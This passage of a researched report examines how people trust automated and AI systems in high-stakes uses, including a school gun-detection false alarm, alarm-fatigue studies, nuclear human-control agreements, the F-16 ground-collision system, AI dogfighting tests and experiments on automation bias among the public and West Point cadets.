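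That may well be true, and detecting the officers' guns is decent evidence for it. But parents and teachers were relying on the whole system, including where the cameras pointed. If a gun is equally likely to appear in front of any camera and only a quarter of them run the software, a detector that is 99% accurate will catch it about 25% of the time. In most of this school, the absence of an alert was therefore very weak evidence that there was no gun, although it would be strong evidence of safety in the missile example.

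The district responded by putting Omnilert on more cameras and adding scanners from another company, Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. The scanners check students for weapons as they walk in and can find a gun that a camera cannot see, which in principle makes them the right kind of second sensor. But Evolv had settled a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of making false claims, including that its scanners detect all weapons. Musa also quotes two experts, one on surveillance and one on gun injuries, who knew of no data showing that gun-detection software prevents school shootings.

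The Baltimore County case began on the evening of 20 October 2025, outside Kenwood High School. A 16-year-old had eaten a packet of crisps after football practice and, by his account to The Baltimore Banner, put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert flagged a possible gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- At 7:04 p.m. the system issued an alert.
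- By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Police pointed their guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the bag.

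The human check worked within two minutes, but it didn't protect the student because the software also sends alerts and cancellations to other staff "for awareness". People outside the review could therefore act on an alarm that the reviewers had already rejected. The district's account doesn't explain why the principal did so. By the time the information reached the patrol officers, it described a person with a weapon rather than an image that might show a gun, and they had no reason to think that three people had already ruled out a gun.

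The company and the district both said the technology had worked. Particle News' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* reports that they blamed poor lighting for the mistake and that Omnilert declined to release the image. Omnilert argues that its software exists to pass doubtful cases quickly to a person. That describes the design fairly, but by that standard almost every false alarm would count as a success. Omnilert said its product worked properly both in Nashville, where it missed a gun, and in Baltimore County, where it reported a gun that wasn't there. A school deciding how far to depend on the software needs to know how many guns it misses and how many of its alerts are false. Neither the company's statement on Antioch nor the district's on Kenwood gives those figures.

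A rough calculation suggests why the second figure matters. The county runs the software on more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera gave a false alarm only once in ten years, staff would still have to deal with about two a day, and real guns would be a tiny share of the alerts they saw.

The district kept the system, and its superintendent defended it publicly. The district added reminders about the alerts to annual safety training and told administrators to contact the head of school safety with any concerns. The police agreed to remind school officers of the procedure for after-hours calls. These changes address how people pass on an alert but do not reduce the number of false alarms. Within weeks, another alert led police to search Parkville High School, also in the county, and *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun* reports that they found no threat. The principal told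 families that police had ordered the search "out of an abundance of caution".

### How people respond after many false alarms

The Parkville search shows that one embarrassing false alarm doesn't necessarily make people ignore the next alarm, but repeated false alarms can. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students do a demanding computer task while alarms interrupted them. In different conditions, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The other students answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

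If true and false alarms sound the same, a person who matches by answering a quarter of them misses three-quarters of the real emergencies. Answering all of them or none would usually be better, depending on the stakes, even though matching feels like a sensible compromise. If only one alarm in a thousand were true, matching would mean ignoring nearly all of them, but the students in the experiment didn't face alarms that unreliable or situations that dangerous.

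False alarms may also do more damage than misses. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave participants a tracking task and an automated aid that warned them of faults in a second task. For some participants the aid tended to raise false alarms, and for others it tended to miss faults. Misses mainly made people less willing to relax when the aid was silent. False alarms had that effect too, but they also made people less willing to respond to warnings and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

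Evidence from real work is mixed. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they were ignoring the true ones or reacting to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They had their own view of the traffic and could judge which cases were serious without the alarm. The students lacked this advantage, and a missile-warning officer mostly lacks it too.

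In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Because this was not an experiment, places with many false warnings may differ in ways the analysis missed. But the study is valuable because the members of the public who ignored warnings were risking their own lives, and even that danger did not keep them attentive.

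People who review alerts may also miss real threats because they see so few of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Baltimore County's reviewers were right to cancel the Kenwood alert, but after hundreds of false alarms over crisp packets and umbrellas, a reviewer could cancel an alert for a real gun just as quickly.

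### Agreements on human control of nuclear launch

Governments have mostly responded to the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch by saying that a person will make the decision. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in an on-the-record press gaggle (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The declaration did not define control or include a way to check compliance.

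The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted a year later on 1 December, goes further by demanding human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system for nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

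RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France thought the resolution left out the benefits AI could bring to these systems, and that Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. These stated objections were not to human control itself. The resolution isn't legally binding, so voting for it would have had little legal effect on them. They may have wanted to avoid even being expected to explain how their systems work.

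In May 2026, countries tried again at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sethi and Samudra write in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (2026) that proposals on human control had unusually broad support at first, but Russia called the reference unnecessary and it disappeared from the draft. The conference then ended without any agreed document. Sethi and Samudra suspect that the nuclear powers are keeping the issue as a bargaining chip.

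In September 2026, two members of the US Congress urged President Donald Trump to get Xi to commit to keeping humans in control of nuclear launches (The Hitavada, *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published the same month, says governments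 have found it fairly easy to disavow launch decisions by AI but have made no formal commitment to renounce them.

Even a binding version of the Lima statement would leave much of the danger in place, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who launches because a screen wrongly shows an attack still has full control of that decision. Britain and France have adopted broader wording, quoted in the UN resolution, that promises human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That would cover the warning as well as the launch. The officer who handled the 1983 warning had his own reason to doubt it and a few minutes to do so, but none of these texts requires governments to give their officers either.

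## Fighter pilots and automation: how a safety system won trust

A fighter pilot about to hit the ground has even less time to act than a missile-warning officer, and may be unconscious. American F-16s therefore carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes the controls, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Pilots resisted it for years but now largely accept it, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the view that trust must be low where failure can kill. Like Aegis and Patriot, it is conventional automation, not AI.

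### How the system decides to take over

Auto-GCAS deals with crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft, but the pilot is distracted or disoriented, or has passed out during a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from the company that developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

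1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's flight path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the map.
4. It compares the flight path with this profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
5. If so, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and returns control once the danger has passed.

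The recovery begins about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when such a pull-up would still clear the ground. At 450 knots, an F-16 covers about 350 metres in that time. The pilot can override the recovery or switch the whole system off.

Waiting this long largely avoids the base-rate problem of missile warning. An alarm that sounded whenever an F-16 flew fast and low towards a hill would nearly always be false, because fighter pilots do that on purpose. But pilots who are conscious and know where the ground is rarely wait that long to pull up, so most of those who do are in real danger. Terrain also doesn't move, and an enemy can't disguise it.

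### Why saving the pilot came third

The designers' priorities for the system were, in order, to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, not to impede the mission, and to avoid collisions (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

Putting the system's purpose last may seem odd, because an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, while missing a necessary one means losing a life and an aircraft. If the gain from a needed recovery and the loss from missing one add up to 999 times the harm of an unneeded one, the reliance threshold is 0.001. On that basis, the system should intervene at the slightest sign of danger.

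That calculation treats each recovery separately, but a pilot who has had several unnecessary ones can switch the system off. Let r be the share of crashes it prevents when it is on, and k the share of crashes that would happen with it on. The share it actually prevents is

rk.

An eager system that prevents 99% of crashes, but which annoyed pilots leave on only 60% of the time, prevents about 59% overall. A more patient system that prevents 95% and stays on all the time prevents 95%. (Both examples assume that pilots are equally likely to crash whether it is on or off.)

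Niedober and colleagues report that earlier systems gave so many unnecessary warnings of approaching terrain that pilots turned them off. An analysis for the Pentagon in 2005–06 found that fighter and attack aircraft were flying into the ground as often as before, despite numerous warning systems. Even a perfect warning could not have helped an unconscious pilot.

Engineers ran flight tests in 1997, with Swedish support, to find out how late an automatic recovery had to be for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. The tests showed that time was a better measure, and that a single figure of 1.5 seconds was a good approximation.

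Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms contributed most to test pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS. Using a recovery manoeuvre the pilots knew from training also helped. In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons contrasts Auto-GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to interrupt people writing documents and "had zero shared intent with its users".

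### From resistance to acceptance

Engineers began work on the system in 1984, but the Air Force introduced it only in 2014. US Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describe "fierce resistance" from pilots. Funding was also short until 2003, when the defence secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, so distrust does not explain all of the 30 years.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) used questionnaires, interviews and observation to study 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. Some of the pilots thought that the system would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. Some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash, so supporters promoted the system as a way to improve combat performance as well as safety. Rumours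 also damaged trust, including one that blamed Auto-GCAS for failing to prevent the crash of an aircraft that had not been carrying it.

Eleven of the pilots marked their first and latest levels of trust on a graph, against how capable they thought the system was. At first they mostly trusted it less than its capability warranted, but with experience their trust rose to just below that level. Most were comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and then reports what it did to the human.

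The graph is limited evidence of calibrated trust, because the pilots both rated their own trust and estimated the system's capability. It shows that they thought they trusted the system about the right amount, but not whether their trust matched its actual reliability. They also had to remember how they had felt at the start, a median of two and a half years earlier. As Koltai and colleagues acknowledge, people who helped to test a system may be inclined to favour it.

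Evidence from ordinary pilots came later. Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots taken shortly after the system entered service. The journal version, *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019), reports a strong relationship between how useful pilots found the system and how they used it. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most must have formed their opinions from training, stories and other pilots.

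Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer study. They judged that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately, and found that the lives it had saved helped to build this trust. Pilots remained healthily sceptical, and activations did not harm the system's reputation. When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware. That may often have been fair, but a failed recovery is just as deadly whether a broken sensor or bad software caused it.

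### What the saves prove

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. Neither count is dated, so the total may have risen. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

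These counts leave out unwanted activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they show that it is useful but not how reliable it is. Its designers wanted it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in the historical record. Even 12 successes without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that it works at least 78% of the time.

But a save is unusually persuasive, because the aircraft's display can record the whole event and the pilot is alive to talk about it. In one of Lockheed Martin's examples, a student pilot passed out during a hard manoeuvre, and Auto-GCAS had already begun to pull up when he came round. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes an allied pilot who lost consciousness on a training flight in May 2016 and later met some of the people who had tested the system. When a pilot is unconscious, it is fairly clear what would have happened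 without the recovery. The Army's early claims about Patriot's success against Scuds were much harder to check, and shrank when people checked them.

A system's success can also lead pilots to trust it too much. Three of the 15 test pilots in Koltai and colleagues' study said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one pilot said he already felt more comfortable flying lower. Part of the concern was a pair of arrowheads on the display, which move towards each other as a recovery approaches and meet when it begins. The arrowheads show pilots what the system is about to do, but pilots could also use them to see how close to the ground they can fly. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the arrowheads could change how operational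 pilots fly.

This overtrust would have to be extreme to cancel the system's benefit. If the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into dangerous situations 50 times as often to die at the same rate as without it. If it prevents 90%, ten times as often would be enough. But pilots who deliberately rely on it may get into situations its designers did not plan for, where it would prevent a smaller share of crashes.

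### AI in a dogfight

Air combat involves many more decisions than when to pull up. The Air Combat Evolution programme, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2019, used close-range dogfights to study whether pilots would trust an AI with some of those decisions. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) explains that military planners expected pilots to fly alongside increasingly capable drones. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) recounts that in 2020 the best of the competing AI programs beat an expert human pilot in simulated dogfights. A pilot could accept that the AI was skilful and still not want to sit in an aircraft it was flying.

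The programme therefore tried to measure trust during flight. Cockpit sensors in two-seat L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa recorded pilots' physical responses (DARPA, 2023). Researchers also tracked where pilots looked. SoarTech combined physical data with records of how pilots interacted with the AI, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The reasoning is that a pilot who trusts the AI can concentrate on managing the wider battle, while one who doesn't will keep checking how the AI is flying or take back control.

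These measures don't rely on what pilots say about themselves, but they are hard to interpret. A pilot's heart may race because of g-forces or excitement rather than distrust. A pilot who keeps glancing at the AI's flying may trust it exactly as much as they should. Taking back control is clearer evidence of how much a pilot trusts the AI, but researchers can't tell whether that trust is calibrated unless they know whether the AI was about to make a mistake.

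DARPA held a trust exercise in simulators in January 2023 and planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI can fly with safety pilots aboard. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the Air Force's account of the X-62A's work in 2023. *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, published by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, adds that the AI flew against a human-piloted F-16 at distances as short as 2,000 feet. It also reports that the program had made more than 60 test flights by early 2026 and that safety pilots never had to disengage the AI.

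The flying was impressive, but 60 flights without a disengagement are still compatible with a true rate of about one per 20 flights. The AI programs also changed during the tests, so the flights didn't all test the same system. A safety pilot who can take over at any moment also depends on the AI much less than a pilot who can't.

The tests were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's work had not included real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air-to-air combat. In a later test, AI aboard an experimental fighter evaded a simulated incoming missile, according to a Defense One report relayed by AIAA (2026), an American aerospace society. Missile evasion resembles Auto-GCAS more than dogfighting does, because the task is fairly narrow and the pilot's life is at stake. But an enemy can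 redesign a missile, which makes a good test record less reassuring.

### Keeping limits on whoever is flying

A newer safety system restricts the aircraft without taking over suddenly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests in which software on the X-62A blended a human pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It uses control barrier functions, which measure how much margin remains before the aircraft reaches a limit. If h is the margin, such a controller typically requires

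dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as the limit approaches. With α at 0.1 per second, a pilot 1,000 feet above a minimum height could descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 100 feet above it only at 10.

The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Fourteen is a small number, and a human was flying in every case. But the same method could in principle restrain an AI pilot, so people would need to trust the AI only within known limits. The method works best for limits that engineers can write as numbers, such as height or speed, and nobody has a comparable formula for whether a person on the ground is a combatant.

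The Air Force is also putting autonomy software on ordinary F-16s. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) reports that six modified aircraft now fly with it under a programme called VENOM. A human pilot commands the take-off and can override the AI, and one switch sets which of them is in control. The switch makes confusion about who is flying less likely, which matters given the Patriot crew that fired by making a launcher ready. Having a pilot aboard also lets the Air Force build up a record of flights while someone can still correct mistakes.

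### Wingmen without anyone aboard

Uncrewed wingmen have nobody aboard to correct mistakes. Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) describes air combat as moving towards teams in which one human pilot directs several autonomous aircraft.

Pilots had doubts about this idea while it was still a written description. In interviews with 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots, the main barrier to trusting an autonomous wingman was the concern that directing it would add to an already heavy workload. The pilots also worried about its reliability, its ability to adapt to new situations and the lack of a human decision-maker in its cockpit. Auto-GCAS raises few of these worries because it gives the pilot nothing to do. A pilot who distrusts a wingman has to check its work, which takes attention away from flying and may outweigh the wingman's benefits.

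Those pilots also saw benefits, above all that a wingman could take on dangerous jobs in place of a person. After the interviews, many of them watched a video of a related system preventing a mid-air collision during a close, high-speed pass. The interviewers noticed that the pilots' trust rose almost at once. They recommended using videos to build trust, but warned that people with little experience of the system could come to trust it too much. That warning matters because manufacturers and programme offices have good reason to choose clips that show success.

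Another problem arises when fighter pilots work with several drone wingmen, because one unreliable drone can lower trust in the reliable ones. Lyons studied this effect, and PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that giving the drones different names and suggesting they had different capabilities did not significantly reduce it. Lee and See would call this spillover low specificity. It isn't always a mistake, however, since a failure in one drone is good evidence about another that runs the same software.

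On 6 April 2026, a prototype of the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter made by General Atomics, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt. A joint review by the Air Force and the company found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance. People had good reason to trust other YFQ-42As less, at least until engineers had corrected the fault. The crash gave them much less reason to doubt uncrewed aircraft from other manufacturers, or the YFQ-42A's ability to choose tactics.

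Pilots' trust may also change within a single flight. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from Canada's defence department, argue in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* that most models treat trust as static, although both trust and the level of trust people require can vary. A pilot might let an uncrewed wingman scout ahead in clear skies but call it back when the enemy starts jamming its communications, even if the pilot still thinks it is just as good.

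### What is missing when a system recommends whom to attack

Auto-GCAS had several advantages in winning trust. Its task was narrow, its successes were easy to see, and it saved its own users, who would probably have died without it. Earlier warning systems also had a narrow task and protected the user, yet pilots turned them off, so those two conditions were not enough without a very low rate of false alarms. One success can't show how much each of the other conditions contributed.

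Slight evidence suggests that pilots are more willing to accept automation when they have no other way to escape. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, only two of the 13 people interviewed had flown privately. They thought private pilots would welcome an automatic aid more than military pilots would, and one pointed out that private aircraft have no ejection seat. However, they were guessing about an aid that did not yet exist.

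Software that recommends whom to attack usually lacks most of these advantages. Physics and a map are enough to predict whether an aircraft will hit a hill, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on who they are, what they are doing and who is nearby, and an enemy may work hard to hide all of it. The reasons 1.5 seconds worked as a general rule don't apply here, because no amount of waiting guarantees that only true cases remain.

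Success is also harder to confirm. A pilot who survives can say that the system worked, but a destroyed building doesn't show whether the people inside were fighters. If the attackers never find out, they may record mistakes as successes, and a long record would then produce confidence without showing that the system deserves it. Nobody can undo a mistaken strike, whereas a pilot can carry on a few seconds after an unnecessary pull-up.

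Unlike an unconscious pilot, whose only remaining chance is Auto-GCAS, an officer who receives a target recommendation can often wait or look for other evidence. The officer's situation is closer to the pilot's when the recommended target is a missile heading for the officer's own ship, but the *Vincennes* crew also believed, wrongly, that an approaching aircraft was about to attack them.

The last difference is who suffers from mistakes. F-16 pilots suffered the effects of every unwanted activation and could switch the system off, so the designers had to take false alarms seriously before anyone would use it. When targeting software makes a false identification, the person it harms cannot switch it off and has no say in its design. Its users may prefer a system that produces more targets, unless commanders count misidentifications as failures and can find out about them.

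## Experiments: do higher stakes make people trust AI less?

An officer who gets a target recommendation from AI can accept or reject it too readily, and researchers disagree about which is more likely when lives are at stake. Dzindolet and colleagues expected soldiers to rely less on machines when failure carried heavy penalties. Many legal scholars expect soldiers to approve whatever the software suggests. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that other legal scholars keep repeating this assumption without evidence.

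A clean test would give two groups the same task and the same advice, and tell only one group that a mistake could kill someone. None of the four main experiments on military decisions quite does this. Three gave every participant a military task, and the fourth varied how many civilians a strike would endanger. We can still learn a good deal from them about when people follow a machine's advice, but less about the effect of stakes than their titles and summaries suggest.

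### Following a robot that was guessing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people in two experiments to imagine that they controlled an armed drone. In one, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the other, 423 American adults took part online. The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

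Each of the 12 trials had four steps:

1. Eight aerial pictures appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with one symbol for enemies or another for civilians.
2. One picture came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, and how confident they were.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer.
4. The participant fired a missile or withdrew.

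The robot claimed to be analysing the pictures, but it was guessing. It disagreed on half the trials, whether or not the participant was right. When it disagreed, students reversed their answers 58% of the time and online participants 67%. Almost nobody changed their answer when it agreed.

Before hearing from the robot, students were right 72% of the time and online participants 65%. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 54% and 41%, and the second figure is worse than a coin toss. Because participants were usually right at first, their frequent changes of mind turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. Accuracy fell only on the trials where the robot disagreed, so over the whole task it dropped about half as far, to roughly 63% and 53%.

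Whether this was foolish depends on what participants could have known. Suppose a person is right with probability a and the robot with probability r, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)],

which is above one half whenever r is larger than a. Someone who is right 70% of the time, and thinks the robot is right 90% of the time, should give it a 79% chance of being right in a disagreement. That person should reverse. Online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. Their mistake was less in how they responded to the disagreement than in what they believed about the robot. Because it was guessing, it was right in only about 30% of disagreements.

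Participants had little chance of finding this out, because the researchers never told them which answers were correct and had set the robot to agree with them in the practice trial. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty. But even a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a 70%-accurate person on about four trials in 12, and this one disagreed on six. The robot had also told them that it could make mistakes, but this evidently had little effect.

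People mostly changed their answers when they were unsure. Those who kept their answers after a disagreement had started out about 66% confident, and those who reversed had started at about 50%. The robot's physical presence made no difference. A machine that only displayed its verdict as text changed people's minds in 65% of disagreements, compared with 68% or 69% for the versions that talked.

All of them had committed to an answer before the robot spoke. The Fort Sill students who mostly preferred their own answers to the aid's had also answered first, although they were not reconsidering one picture at a time. Making people answer first therefore does not reliably protect against overtrust.

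High stakes did not prevent overtrust in this study, but they may have reduced it. Every participant heard about civilian deaths, and there was no low-stakes version for comparison. There was also no human adviser, so participants might have deferred to a stranger just as often. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real targeting and that future work should test people with relevant expertise.

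The instructions also said that enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire was no safer than firing, and participants only had to judge which identification was more likely to be right. Even so, the robot persuaded people not to kill more easily than it persuaded them to kill. The odds that participants would go against their first identification when deciding whether to fire were more than twice as high if that identification was "enemy" rather than "civilian".

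### A little knowledge of AI

Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent followed it more often. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI are harder to mislead, using a sample of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds they had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds an adviser then gave a verdict, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either having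 "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it. They also decided at random whether the advice was right.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed a fully trained human slightly more often than a fully trained AI. When the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more often than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a novice analyst.

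Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI by combining quiz answers, familiarity with AI from news and conversation, and experience such as programming into a score from 0 to 1. Reliance on AI rose with this score at first, then fell. They estimate that people with the lowest score switched 20% of the time on an AI's advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They suggest that people with no background are wary of AI, those with some are impressed by it but don't know its limits, and those with a lot know when to check.

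The curve's fall to 16% is uncertain because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and nobody scored above 0.86. The 16% appears to be the fitted curve's value at a score of 1. At 0.86 the curve gives about 19%, close to its starting value. The location of the peak is also uncertain. The raw averages peak near the average score of 0.23, but the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42. If the fitted curve is right, switching increased with knowledge over the range where most people scored. An army that gives beginners a short course on AI might move them towards the peak.

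Switching is also a poor measure of overtrust, because a person who corrects a mistake switches too. Horowitz and Kahn report better evidence in their appendix. For participants who had done badly in practice, they examined switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The share that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. So knowledgeable people may not have followed the AI much less, but they seem to have chosen better moments to follow it. They may also have been more careful in general, since the experiment did not randomly assign AI knowledge.

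Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. People who got none right later changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with about 18% for those who got all five right. The exception was a fully trained human analyst, who persuaded good and bad performers equally often.

Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as stakes rose. Their own experiment does not test this because every participant identified military aircraft. The researchers recommend that future studies add a civilian task for comparison.

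### What West Point cadets did differently

Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public on the ground that soldiers had no reason to do this task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, put that to the test. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets switched about half as often:

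| Kind of advice | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser described as fully tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched much less often than the public in both sets of figures, so that comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

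The cadets cared how well the adviser had been tested, but hardly cared whether it was a human or a machine. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as fully tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as the "justified confidence" that West Point tries to teach. Relying on such a label is sensible, but in this experiment it carried no information, because the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. The cadets trusted the adviser according to what they were told about it, and in service they would depend on the Army to tell them the truth. Patriot crews had learned to trust a system that tests had repeatedly shown to misclassify targets.

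Cadets were also less likely to switch to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public did this 9% of the time and cadets 3.9%. These seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, which was correct about half the time. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18% for the public and 8% for cadets in rounds where the AI was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

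Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure looks doubtful, because if only half of the advice was correct, people would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer after the AI agreed. They do caution that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it, without distrusting the machine.

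It is tempting to credit West Point's teaching, which included a year-long theme on humans and machines in 2024–25. Kahn and colleagues think it probably helped but write that they "cannot definitively prove" it. The groups differed in many other ways:

- Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, and the public 52%.
- The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public came from nine countries.
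- The public answered in 2022, and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to far more people.
- Fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey, and those who did earned bonus points on a course for finishing it.

The adjusted comparison also suggests that AI education alone does not explain the cadets' better performance. Cadets still made fewer errors after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and AI background itself did not predict errors. (The analysis assumed a linear relationship, so it would have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.) The cadets' advantage could come from military training in general, the kind of person who gets into West Point, or greater effort on a military task.

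Cadets and the public relied on the same advice at very different rates, even though their average trust in AI was almost the same. On an index of trust from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. Cadets were more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers, and they were less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people. Surveys that only ask soldiers how much they trust AI could therefore miss differences in how much they rely on it.

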